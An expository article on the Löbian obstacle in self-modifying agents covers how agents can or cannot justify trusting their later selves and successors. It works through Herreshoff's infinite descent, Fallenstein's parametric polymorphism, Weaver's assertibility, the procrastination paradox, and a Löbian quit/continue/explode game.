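The table below shows what an agent without self-trust chooses on day 1 of the two-day register problem, under the paper's two criteria and the rule from Wei Dai's argument. The entries are deductions from the definitions, not results from the 2013 paper. They assume that the registers are still untouched, that the off switch provably works and that nothing else can write to the registers.

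| Criterion | Does it license stopping? | Does it license continuing? | What happens on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to G | No | No | The default decides |
| Leads to ∅ or G | Yes | No | Stopping is the only option with a licence |
| Highest provable lower bound | Yes, the bound is $0 | No, the bound is −$1,000 | The agent stops |

Under "leads to G", stopping fails because it leaves the registers untouched, which pays $0 and does not achieve the goal. The statement "if the agent stops, then G" would also be true if the agent never stopped. But if the agent stops whenever its rule allows, a consistent T cannot prove that it never stops, for the same reason that T could not rule out the destructive option in the earlier two-day problem. Continuing fails both because the agent cannot prove that its later self will prove only true things and because it cannot prove that its later self will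 find an answer.

Under "leads to ∅ or G", stopping passes because it provably leaves the registers untouched. A failed search on day 2 no longer counts against continuing. But continuing still fails, because the agent cannot rule out that its later self will write a wrong pair based on a false proof.

The rule picks the action with the highest provable lower bound, which for stopping is $0. If it continues, the agent cannot rule out a loss of $1,000, the worst payoff in the problem. As with the two buttons, checking in a fixed order does not help, because the agent does not know on day 1 which pair will be right.

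These entries apply only to agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes this as the case tiling research has historically studied.

In the top row of the table, the criterion licenses neither option, so the outcome depends on the default the builder set. If the default is to stay on, the agent learns on day 2 that the numbers must have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. It has no later decisions to make, so it can prove that writing 2 and 6 leads to G, and it earns $20. If the builder instead relaxes the criterion to "∅ or G" and has the agent take any option the criterion licenses, the agent stops on day 1 and earns nothing.

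The relaxed criterion therefore makes this agent worse off. Allowing ∅ lowers the standard enough for stopping to meet it, but continuing still fails because the agent has no new reason to trust its later self. The stricter criterion does not solve the problem either, since the agent reached day 2 only because its builder had left it running by default. If the default had been to power off, the agent would have earned nothing under either criterion.

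### Permission without compulsion

Soon after the paper appeared, Wei Dai asked in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* whether a construction by Benja Fallenstein solved the problem of an agent that cannot decide against suicide. He added that the paper did not seem to address the problem, because all its criteria accept "null or goal" and suicide leads to null (∅). An agent using them, he said, would struggle to decide against suicide "for an even more immediate reason" than self-distrust. Yudkowsky replied that suicide permitted by the null option is a different issue from suicide mandated by self-distrust.

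Giving the register agent full self-trust shows the difference. It can now prove that its later self will write only a correct pair or leave the registers alone, so continuing leads to ∅ or G. Stopping still leads to ∅. The criterion permits both actions and gives no reason to prefer either, so the agent may stop arbitrarily. Wei Dai described this indecision. If the agent loses its self-trust again, it is no longer permitted to continue and must stop. Self-distrust creates this compulsion, but under this criterion it takes effect only because ∅ is a permitted outcome, which makes stopping permissible.

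The two problems need separate solutions. Yudkowsky wrote that Fallenstein's construction removed an agent's distrust of its offspring, and that work on an agent's trust in itself was still under way. If that work fully succeeded, it would let an agent prove that continuing is acceptable, but it would not give the agent a reason to continue if its criterion also accepts ∅.

The obvious remedy is to rank G above ∅. The agent would take an action that provably leads to G if it could find one, and otherwise an action that provably leads to ∅ or G. This works on day 2, when the agent writes 2 and 6 rather than leaving the registers alone. On day 1, an agent without self-trust still stops, because it has no action that provably leads to G. An agent with self-trust still faces a tie between stopping and continuing, because it cannot prove on day 1 that its later self will find the right pair. To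 break the tie in favour of continuing, it would have to prefer a chance of $20 to a certain $0, and neither criterion takes probabilities into account.

A parent has the same problem when it judges designs. An offspring that cannot write to the registers satisfies "∅ or G", as does any inert object. In the register example, the criterion accepts any option that provably pays at least $0. Economists call this satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a fixed threshold instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky concedes in his announcement of the paper that satisficing is too weak for agents with limited computing power, and that such agents cannot maximise either. Raising the threshold to $20 would exclude the useless designs, but it would also bring back "leads to G", under which the parent must prove that the offspring's search will succeed.

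### When stopping does not lead to ∅

In the register example, an agent that does nothing loses nothing. Suppose instead that a cooling pump needs the two numbers, and that leaving the registers untouched until the end of day 2 also costs $1,000. Stopping then fails under "∅ or G" as well as under "leads to G", because it causes a loss. The provable lower bound is −$1,000 for both stopping and continuing, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer stopping, though it still has no proof in favour of continuing. The parent can also no longer prove that an inactive offspring leads to ∅, so even if it trusts every proof the offspring finds, it must also show that the offspring will find one in time.

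A designer might try to avoid this by defining ∅ as whatever would have happened without the agent. The pump would have failed anyway, so its failure would count as ∅, and the criterion would again allow the agent to stop despite the $1,000 loss. "Nothing important has changed" and "the agent has changed nothing important" describe the same outcome only if the world would have stayed the same without the agent. If things would have gotten worse, the designer has to decide which of the two the agent should guarantee.

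Stopping can also do harm if the agent has left a task half done. Suppose it can write to only one register a day, and on day 1 it wrote 2. If it stops on the morning of day 2, one register holds 2, the other is untouched, and the loss is $1,000. It should write 6 instead, and because it has no further decisions to make, it can prove that doing so leads to G. But on day 1, an agent without self-trust could not have justified writing the 2, because it could not prove that its later self would finish the job correctly. It would have stopped before writing anything. Such an agent therefore cannot complete a task that takes several steps, even if every step is easy.

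An offspring that is already running is harder to deal with than a half-written pair. Suppose the agent has built a copy of itself that can also write to the registers. If the agent switches itself off, the copy keeps running. To prove that stopping leads to ∅, the agent would have to trust the copy's decisions, and the Löbian obstacle prevents that. The agent would therefore have to disable the copy before stopping. If it had built only offspring that reason in weaker systems, it could certify their proofs and leave them running.

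Self-distrust can also favour stopping when the criterion does not mention ∅. Suppose the agent learns the required numbers early and writes 2 and 6 on day 1, with a day still to go. If it stops immediately, the numbers stay where they are, so stopping provably leads to G. If it continues, it cannot prove that its later self won't overwrite them. The strict criterion "leads to G" did not permit the agent to stop while the registers were untouched, but now it permits only stopping.

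## Early attempts to license trust in successors (2012 to 2015)

The agent in the two-day problem would keep running if it could prove that its later self would decide well. Adding that trust as an axiom about the agent's own proof system makes the system inconsistent, so researchers instead tried changing the system that the later self uses, the guarantee that the agent requires, and the kinds of action that need a guarantee. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two such constructions and argued against a simpler rule.

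### Infinite descent

In an ordinary tower of theories, an agent can certify only a successor at a lower level, and eventually the levels run out. Marcello Herreshoff's construction, the infinite descent, is a tower of theories D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, with no lowest level. An agent that reasons in D₀ approves a successor that reasons in D₁, which approves one that reasons in D₂, without end.

The simplest way to arrange this would be to let each Dₙ consist of PA plus the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. The definition looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory, and the sequence never ends. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

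But the theories in this simple version are inconsistent, because PA can prove, in a single general statement, that every theory in the list proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that no consistent chain of theories allows this, according to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025).

Herreshoff therefore made the trust conditional on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. All proofs in ZFC can be arranged in a list. For each sentence A, Dₙ has the axiom "if none of the first n proofs in ZFC reaches a contradiction, and Dₙ₊₁ proves A, then A". If ZFC is consistent, then for any particular n, PA can prove that the first n proofs contain no contradiction by going through them one by one, so Dₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove the general statement that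 this holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. PA therefore no longer proves the general statement that made the simple version inconsistent.

The argument that D₀ is consistent is short. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives a version of it for a related sequence.

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and that the k-th proof in the list is the first to reach a contradiction. From Dₖ onwards the condition is false, so the extra axioms have no effect and Dₖ is equivalent to PA.
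2. Dₖ₋₁ then amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for PA, Dₖ₋₂ is one level higher, and D₀ is k levels above PA in the ordinary tower. ZFC proves that every finite level of that tower is consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then D₀ is consistent".
4. Now suppose that D₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can confirm this by a finite calculation, and with line 3 it can then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

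If ZFC is consistent, so is D₀. Löb's theorem does not apply, because no theory in the list has to prove that its own theorems are true.

This lets an agent approve its own continuation, as long as it moves one step down the list each day. In the two-day problem, it reasons in D₀ on day 1 and in D₁ on day 2. D₀ proves that D₁ is sound, and therefore that the later self will do good. The provable lower bound for continuing rises to 100, so the agent turns down both the free shutdown and the $10. Its successors also keep most of their strength, because every Dₙ contains all the finite levels of the ordinary tower. Every agent in the line can still prove, for example, that all hydras die.

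The drawback is that the theories in the sequence, though consistent, are unsound, because each one proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. For any particular k, each theory also proves that the k-th ZFC proof does not derive a contradiction. An agent that uses such a theory therefore expects a contradiction to turn up eventually, but not by any date it can name.

Suppose a machine searches through proofs in ZFC and sounds an alarm if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the alarm will never sound, but an agent that reasons in D₀ can prove that it will. If the agent wants the alarm to sound some day, it can build the machine and consider its work done.

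Albert Visser used nearly the same device in mathematical logic, with a slightly weaker set theory in the condition. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce his construction and note that its theories also prove false statements about what exists.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which dates from 2012, avoids the false belief and lets every agent in the line use the same system. Its name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any value of an unspecified parameter. Here the parameter is a number κ. The system, which can be written PA(κ), is PA with a new symbol κ for some natural number that the axioms do not specify, plus one family of axioms:

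*If κ > 0 and PA(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

An agent may take an action only if it proves in PA(κ) that nothing bad will happen today or in the κ days after. Suppose it considers leaving itself running until tomorrow.

1. If κ = 0, the guarantee covers only today, and the agent can check today directly.
2. If κ > 0, tomorrow's self will act only on a proof that nothing bad happens tomorrow or in the κ days after tomorrow.
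3. The axiom turns this proof into the fact that nothing bad happens tomorrow or in the κ − 1 days after tomorrow.
4. That period ends on the same day as today's guarantee, so the agent has the proof it needs.

Going from "provable" to "true" shortens the guarantee by one day, but the later self's guarantee lasts exactly one day longer than the agent needs. Löb's theorem concerns systems that can infer a statement, unchanged, from the fact that it is provable. PA(κ) can do this only for sentences that do not mention κ, and only if κ > 0. It can prove "if κ > 0, then PA(κ) is consistent", but it cannot prove that κ > 0, because it would then prove its own consistency.

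The axioms are true whatever natural number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, so everything PA(κ) proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms for κ = 1 amount to exactly this, so they are true as well, and the same step leads to 2, 3 and every later number. An outsider who sees this can replace κ with a million and conclude that the agent's action is safe for a million days. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because it cannot rule out that κ is 0.

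In the two-day problem, if κ = 0, only today's payoff counts, so continuing is worth 0. If κ is at least 1, the agent can prove that continuing pays 100. The provable lower bound for continuing is therefore 0. The agent no longer has to stop to avoid a possible catastrophe, but stopping and continuing are now tied, so an offer of $10 to stop still makes it stop. The guarantee also works much better for prohibitions than for projects. An agent that must finish a bridge within κ days can never start one that takes a week, because κ might be less than seven.

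### A separate rule for internal changes

A designer could also give the agent two rules. Before it acts on the outside world, it must prove that the action leads to G. Before it changes itself, or leaves itself running, it only has to prove that its later self will follow the same two rules. It can prove this by reading its own code, without assuming that whatever its later self proves is true. Löb's theorem therefore does not block the proof, and the agent can always approve its own continuation.

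Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued against splitting the criterion this way. An agent that is part of the world has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings. A robot might open its own case and replace a memory chip with its arm, or copy its program to a rented server. The split rule would treat these as internal changes or outside actions depending on where the designer drew the line, even though their effects on later decisions might be identical. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a related reason for a single criterion. A self-improving system might spread across many computers until no single machine is the agent.

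The rule for internal changes also does not mention G. An agent could switch itself off or replace itself with a program that never does anything, because in either case it would never act without a proof. The rule permits both continuing and self-termination, much as the "∅ or G" criterion does for an agent with full self-trust, and it gives no reason to prefer continuing. It also does not distinguish a rewrite that improves the agent's chances of reaching G from one that moves the agent to a computer about to catch fire.

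A designer who believes T is sound can conclude that following the rules will do no harm. The agent follows the rules but cannot reach that conclusion, so it cannot judge whether a change to itself serves the rules' purpose.

### Weaver's assertible soundness

Weaver took up the problem at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. His proposal adds a notion of *assertibility* to the agent's system. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a formal proof in some fixed system.

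Weaver's axioms let an agent infer "A is assertible" from A, a step he calls capture. They do not include the reverse step, release, from "A is assertible" to A. He thought release was circular, because accepting it would mean declaring every justification valid, including those that had themselves used release. The self-referential sentence L, defined as "L is not assertible", shows what would go wrong.

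1. Assume L. By capture, L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false.
2. With release, "L is assertible" would imply L. Since L is false, L is not assertible.
3. But that is exactly what L claims, so L is true after all, and the system contains a contradiction.

Without release, the reasoning stops at line 1. The system must also drop the usual assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because that assumption would give it another way to derive that a contradiction is assertible.

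A system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is assertible. One of its axioms declares its main axioms assertible, and capture establishes that this axiom is assertible too. The system can then show line by line that each inference in a proof preserves assertibility. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because without release the system cannot conclude that it *is* consistent.

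Weaver then changed the agent's licence so that whenever a sentence A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. If an assistant that uses the same system reports a proof of A, the agent can conclude that A is assertible and act without checking the proof. The new rule also covers the disjunction that the earlier widened licence could not handle. An agent that proves "A or □A" can conclude that A is assertible, because each half implies it. Similarly, if the agent proves that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, then "A(n) holds for all n" is assertible, and the agent may act on that.

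The drawback is that the agent's starting axioms must be true. Weaver showed that if they are, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent system that can prove that it proves 0 = 1. It therefore also proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence is assertible, and the agent is licensed to take any action.

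This covers an assistant that reports theorems but not a successor that acts, because an agent that puts a successor in charge has to approve every judgement the successor might make rather than a single report. Weaver suggested avoiding the problem by letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The restriction helps an agent that wants a faster theorem prover, but it doesn't solve the two-day problem. Someone has to choose on day 2, and if the agent keeps that choice for itself, it still has to decide on day 1 whether to trust its later choice.

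For successors that do act, Weaver added an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each larger than the next by one. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before "G comes about". The second agent needs κ₂ layers. When the first agent reasons about the second agent's proofs, it can show only that their conclusions are assertible, which adds a layer. Since κ₁ is κ₂ + 1, the first agent may activate the second. By the same argument, each later agent may activate its successor, and all of them use the same system.

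No natural numbers can serve as these constants, because natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The system is still consistent, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the constants, and natural numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He thought that the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also had "a nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable without changing the problem.

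### An axiom of trust that proves too much

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares examined the opposite case, in which an agent does trust its later versions. Their agent has three parts. A *suggester* proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default, which the builder specifies in a *fallback policy*. They suggest "do nothing" as a starting point, because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester can be clever and unreliable, because the agent never acts on its proposals without a valid proof.

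The agent compares expected payoffs, so it can act while uncertain about its environment. It treats a change to its own code like any other action, and even leaving the code alone counts as choosing a successor. The suggester might propose replacing the agent with a new version of the same design.

1. The new fallback policy, if followed, would do at least as well as the old one. Fallenstein and Soares take this as an assumption about the particular change.
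2. From the new agent's code it follows that it will either take its fallback action or take an action for which it has a valid proof that the action is at least as good.
3. If what the new agent proves is true, it does at least as well as its fallback in both cases.
4. It therefore does at least as well as the old fallback, and the agent may make the change.

People who trust the design would justify it in the same way. Line 3 needs an axiom that whatever the new version proves is true. If the new version uses the same proof system, Löb's theorem implies that this axiom would again let the agent justify every action, even though adopting it looks reasonable. Here the agent would do this by proving that the new fallback, which the builder chose for its safety, is the worst possible policy.

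### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe a case in which the same kind of trust leads to an obvious mistake without any appeal to Löb's theorem, which suggests that this failure is not peculiar to formal proofs. An agent wants a button to be pressed at least once, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in the same position the next day, with the same code. It reasons as follows.

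1. Suppose that I wait today. Tomorrow I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it tomorrow, the button gets pressed.
3. If I wait again tomorrow, it will be because I have found a proof that the button will still be pressed later. I trust my proofs, so it will be pressed.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I may wait today.

The agent waits, then goes through the same argument the next day and waits again, so it never presses the button. Each day's trust would be justified if the next day's self were right, but that self is relying on the day after, and the agent has no reason to act on any day.

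An agent that reasons in ZFC without such trust does better. It cannot prove that the button will be pressed if it waits, so it presses it immediately. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid bringing this paradox back. They also note that a system by Christiano and others, which replaces proofs with probabilities, fails in almost the same way.

Herreshoff's infinite descent also fails, even though its theories are consistent. In this setup, the agent reasons in D₀ on day 0, in D₁ on day 1 and so on, and it waits whenever it can prove that the button will still be pressed. D₀ proves that D₁ is sound, so the agent can prove on day 0 that the button will still be pressed. If ZFC is consistent, the agent can prove this every day, so it waits forever.

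D₀ proves that someone presses the button on some day n. An agent on day n would press it only if it could not justify waiting, and the descent removes that justification only if a contradiction has appeared among the first n proofs in ZFC. D₀ therefore proves that such a contradiction exists. From the agent's point of view, this false belief justifies waiting, because it means the line of trusting successors will end one day and the last of them will press the button.

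Changing the condition would not help. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only *nonstandard models*. This means they are true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a system, the agent presses the button on a day with one of these extra numbers, which never arrives.

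Logicians have since described the limit more precisely. A theory is *2-consistent* if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, R(x, y)", where a computer can check whether R(x, y) holds. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no computer program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh discuss the result and its extensions.

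The button example illustrates the proof informally. "The button gets pressed" has this form because it claims that there is a day on which no string of symbols is a valid argument for waiting. If each theory in the chain proved that the next was sound for such sentences, the agents would all wait, and the first theory would have falsely proved that the button gets pressed. Endless chains are possible if each theory proves only that the next is 1-consistent, a weaker property which means that it proves no false claim that some search will succeed.

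No real machine has infinitely many days. If the agent knows that day 10 is the last, it cannot justify waiting on day 10, so it presses the button then, and the agents who trusted it were right. A known deadline therefore makes the trust harmless. Without a deadline, the correct decision is still obvious to a person, but the argument gets it wrong, so it cannot be relied on when the end date is unknown. Fallenstein and Soares need successors who can approve an indefinite series of rewrites, which also has no last step.

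### Trusting only what a calculation could refute

The simplest repair that Fallenstein and Soares discuss is to start seven levels up the ordinary tower, which allows seven rewrites. They found another one more promising. It uses a sequence of theories from the December 2013 workshop, which Fallenstein worked out with Christiano. In place of the soundness schema, each theory has a single extra axiom about the consistency of the next:

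*Fₙ is PA plus "if the n-th proof in ZFC does not reach a contradiction, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent".*

As before, PA can check the n-th proof, so Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. But these theories are sound. Nearly the same argument as for D₀ shows that they are all consistent if ZFC is, so the extra axiom in each is true.

Consistency is enough for a large class of goals. Consider the claim that the world is never destroyed, and assume that a computer could in principle work out the state of the world on any given day. If the claim were false, the world would be destroyed on some particular day, and a calculation of events up to that day would give a proof of this in Fₙ₊₁. If Fₙ₊₁ also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. An agent that knows Fₙ₊₁ is consistent can therefore conclude that the claim is true if Fₙ₊₁ proves it. The same reasoning works for any claim that a finite calculation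 would refute if it were false.

The agent can approve successors indefinitely, since the index rises with each generation and has no upper limit. The two-day problem requires only consistency, so the agent can prove that its later self will do good, and it refuses the $10 and continues. Each theory is still slightly stronger than the next, because Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent and Fₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. Fallenstein compared the theories by their proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

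The restriction to refutable claims is a more serious drawback. It rules out goals such as "the button is pressed some day", which no finite calculation could refute. "The world is never destroyed" is allowed, but an agent with only that goal can also satisfy it by switching itself off, so it still has no reason to continue.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the repair to agents that collect payoffs over time. Each day's payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the agent gives later days less weight, with weights that have a finite sum. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after day 10 is worth at most 1/1,024 in total. If one plan is worse than another, the difference shows up after finitely many days, once the remaining days are worth too little to make up for it. So if a computer can work out the payoffs, a finite calculation could refute the claim "This plan is at least as good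 as the fallback" if it were false. An agent using Fₙ can therefore trust a successor that proves the claim in Fₙ₊₁.

With these weights, a reward of 1 for pressing the button is worth 1/2 if the agent presses on the first day and at most 1/4 if it waits. If its fallback is to press immediately, no sound theory can prove that waiting is as good, so it presses. If its fallback is to do nothing, waiting passes the test every day, because a plan only has to be at least as good as the fallback. Pressing also passes, but the test doesn't require the agent to choose the better plan.

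### Too little trust and too much

The two-day problem and the original button problem have conflicting requirements. The table gives deductions from the definitions, not results from the papers. In the button problem, each agent waits if it can prove that the button will still be pressed, and otherwise presses it. Under parametric polymorphism, the agent must prove that the button will be pressed within κ days in order to wait.

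| What the agent relies on | Two-day problem, stopping pays 0 | Two-day problem, stopping pays 10 | Button with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, with no trust in its later self | Stops | Stops | Presses at once |
| An axiom that its own system is sound | Any option, since it proves everything | Any option | Never presses |
| Infinite descent | Continues | Continues | Never presses |
| Parametric polymorphism | Tie | Stops | Presses at once |
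| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Continues | Continues | The button gets pressed |

Distrust makes an agent lose 100 in the two-day problem, but it gives the right result in the button problem because it keeps the agent from leaving the work to anyone else. Infinite descent supplies the missing trust, so the agent avoids the loss in the first problem but gets the second one wrong. An agent that trusts its own system outright can justify anything, including waiting.

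Fallenstein's sequence gets both problems right. Its agents do eventually press the button, because if they never did, each would have proved the false statement that it was going to be pressed, and sound theories do not prove false statements. But these agents trust their successors only about claims that a calculation could refute, so they cannot use a successor's proof to justify a worthwhile delay. Even if pressing the button on the second day or later would do more good, an agent may have to press it on the first day because it cannot show that its successors will press it.

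As in the register problem, the effect of distrust depends on the agent's default. Fallenstein and Soares found a strange result for the *Gödel machine*, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Its default is therefore to stay as it is.

A Gödel machine cannot prove that its proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine's unchanged later self could find a proof in favour of any policy, including, by luck, the best one. Because the machine cannot rule out that its later self will be perfect, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself alone, so it keeps running without improving itself. The agent in the two-day problem, by contrast, stops because it cannot rule out that its later self will be disastrous.

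## A worked model with the choices continue, quit and explode

Infinite descent and Fallenstein's sound sequence both give the later self a different proof system from the present self's. *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that all reason in PA and can still trust one another if they search for proofs in the right order. The post builds on Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI announced in 2015, and Fallenstein helped work out the result.

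### The game

An endless line of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, take turns. Agent n has three options:

- quit, which ends the game and pays 0;
- explode, which ends the game and pays −10;
- continue, which pays 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever agent n + 1 goes on to obtain.

For agent 0, the main possibilities are these.

| What the agents do | Payoff for agent 0 |
|---|---|
| Agent 0 quits | 0 |
| Agent 0 continues, agent 1 quits | 1 |
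| Agent 0 continues, agent 1 explodes | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Every agent continues | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 |

If everyone from agent n onwards continues, agent n gets 2¹⁻ⁿ. A program that computed this total would never finish, so the payoff is the limit of the sum. Every agent does best if the whole line continues, but an agent that expects a later explosion should quit.

The two-day problem had a last day, and PA could calculate every payoff on that day directly. Here the value of continuing always depends on another agent's choice, which depends in turn on the choice of the agent after it.

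### How an agent chooses

Each agent has a finite list of utilities, which may differ between agents. It pairs every action with every utility on the list and goes through the pairs from the highest utility to the lowest. For each pair, it determines whether PA proves that the action yields at least that utility, and it takes the action in the first pair for which PA does. If there is no such pair, it takes a default action. This is the rule from the two-day problem, which chooses the action with the highest provable lower bound on utility, except that the agent considers only the values on its list.

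The agent also needs an order for checking pairs with the same utility. Suppose agent 0 has the list 1, 0 and, at each number, checks whether PA proves that exploding yields at least that much utility, then does the same for quitting and then for continuing. If PA is consistent, exploding fails both times, because PA proves that it has a utility of −10. Quitting passes at 0 before the agent checks continuing at 0, so the agent continues only if PA proves that continuing yields at least 1.

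### Claim 1: an agent quits although its successor is harmless

Suppose agent n + 1 first checks whether exploding yields a utility of at least u, for some u above −10, and agent n's list includes a utility above −9 and no higher than 0. Then agent n quits.

1. As in the two-day problem, agent n + 1 would explode on its first check if PA were inconsistent, so a consistent PA cannot prove that it will not explode.
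2. If agent n + 1 explodes, continuing pays agent n only 2⁻ⁿ − 10, which is at most −9. A proof that continuing pays more than −9 would thus be a proof that agent n + 1 does not explode, so PA has no proof of this either.
3. Continuing fails at every utility above −9, and so does exploding. Quitting passes at the first utility that is not above 0, so agent n quits.

Agent n + 1 would not have exploded. Its first check fails because PA proves that exploding yields −10. But it needs a value such as 0 on its list, so that quitting passes before the search reaches −10. An agent whose list held only 5 and −20 could reject every action at 5 and then explode at −20.

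If all the agents check exploding first, they all quit, and agent 0 gets nothing. If agent 0 alone had continued, agent 1 would have quit and agent 0 would have received 1. Agent 0 could have received 2 only if every agent had continued.

### Claim 2: Löb's theorem as a source of trust

Now suppose each agent n first checks whether continuing yields at least uₙ, for some uₙ below 2¹⁻ⁿ. If PA can prove that all the agents have this design, they all continue. Let C be the sentence "every agent continues".

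1. PA proves that if C is true, continuing pays each agent n exactly 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is more than uₙ.
2. Suppose that PA proves C. By line 1, PA then proves for each n that continuing pays agent n at least uₙ.
3. Each agent checks this first. The check succeeds, so every agent continues, and C is true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □C → C.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
6. Since PA really does prove C, lines 2 and 3 apply, and every agent continues.

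Löb's theorem normally keeps a parent from trusting its offspring's proofs, but in this game it creates trust. Because the agents respond to a proof of C by making C true, PA can derive □C → C from their code without any axiom of trust. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, and the agents respond to that proof. *a simple model of the loebstacle* calls such arguments Löbian shortcuts.

The agents in the procrastination paradox also rely on their successors without end, and they never press the button. In this game, an agent that continues collects its 2⁻ⁿ immediately, so a line of agents that continues forever gets the best possible result.

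The same argument fails for agents that check exploding first. At line 3, such an agent reaches the check for continuing only if the check for exploding has failed, and PA cannot show that the check for exploding fails without the assumption that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove "if PA is consistent and proves C, then C", but Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if PA proves C, then C".

### Checking "quit" before "continue"

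An agent can check quitting first without losing its predecessor's trust. Suppose each agent n first checks whether quitting yields at least uₙ, and then whether continuing does, where 0 < uₙ ≤ 2⁻ⁿ. Let D be the sentence "continuing yields at least uₙ for every agent n", and suppose PA proves D. There are two cases.

- If PA is inconsistent, every agent quits on its first check. Continuing would pay agent n its own 2⁻ⁿ and nothing more, which is still at least uₙ.
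- If PA is consistent, the check for quitting fails, because PA proves that quitting pays 0. The check for continuing succeeds, because PA proves D. Every agent continues, and agent n gets 2¹⁻ⁿ.

D is true in both cases. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D. Given that PA is consistent, every agent continues.

This order does no harm because an inconsistency in PA could at worst make the next agent quit, and by then agent n has already collected 2⁻ⁿ. The agent only has to prove that its successor's possible mistake is tolerable, not that the successor will choose well. The utility must be above 0 because otherwise quitting would pass the first check.

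*A simple model of the loebstacle* allows agent n + 1 a utility of up to 2⁻ⁿ. That limit is correct if only this agent checks quitting first. If all the agents do, the limit must be half that, because agent n + 1 can count only on its own reward of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

The table compares four orders, with every agent n using the list 2⁻ⁿ, 0. Its entries follow from the definitions, assuming PA is consistent.

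| Order of checking | What the next agent would do if PA were inconsistent | Agent 0's provable lower bound for continuing | What agent 0 does | What agent 0 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explode first | Explode | −9 | Quits | 0 |
| Quit, continue, explode | Quit | 1 | Continues | 2 |
| Quit, explode, continue | Quit | 1 | Continues | 2 |
| Continue first | Continue | 2 | Continues | 2 |

The "quit, explode, continue" row differs from the post, according to which self-trust fails whenever an agent must check exploding before it reaches a correct statement about continuing. That is too strict for agents that can determine everything PA proves. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove whatever the agent checked first, so the agent would quit before checking exploding. The concern matters more for agents that can only find proofs up to a certain length. If PA contained a contradiction, the proof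 in favour of quitting might be slightly too long for such an agent to find, while the proof in favour of exploding was just short enough.

### Trust that depends on a search order

Whether an agent trusts its successor can depend on the order in which the successor checks its options, even when that order doesn't change what the successor does. Suppose every agent from agent 2 onwards checks continuing first, so PA proves that they all continue. Agent 1 then continues whether it checks exploding or continuing first, because exploding fails the check and continuing passes. But agent 0 relies on agent 1 only if agent 1 checks continuing first. Otherwise agent 0 quits and gives up a payoff of 2.

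The agents' choice also depends on which utilities are on the list. If each agent had only 3 and 0 on its list and checked quitting before continuing, no action would pass at 3, quitting would pass at 0, and they would all quit. A designer who wants the agents to continue has to know roughly how much the line can earn. To make them check continuing first, the designer also has to know that continuing is the right choice, which nobody knows in advance in a problem like the one with the two buttons.

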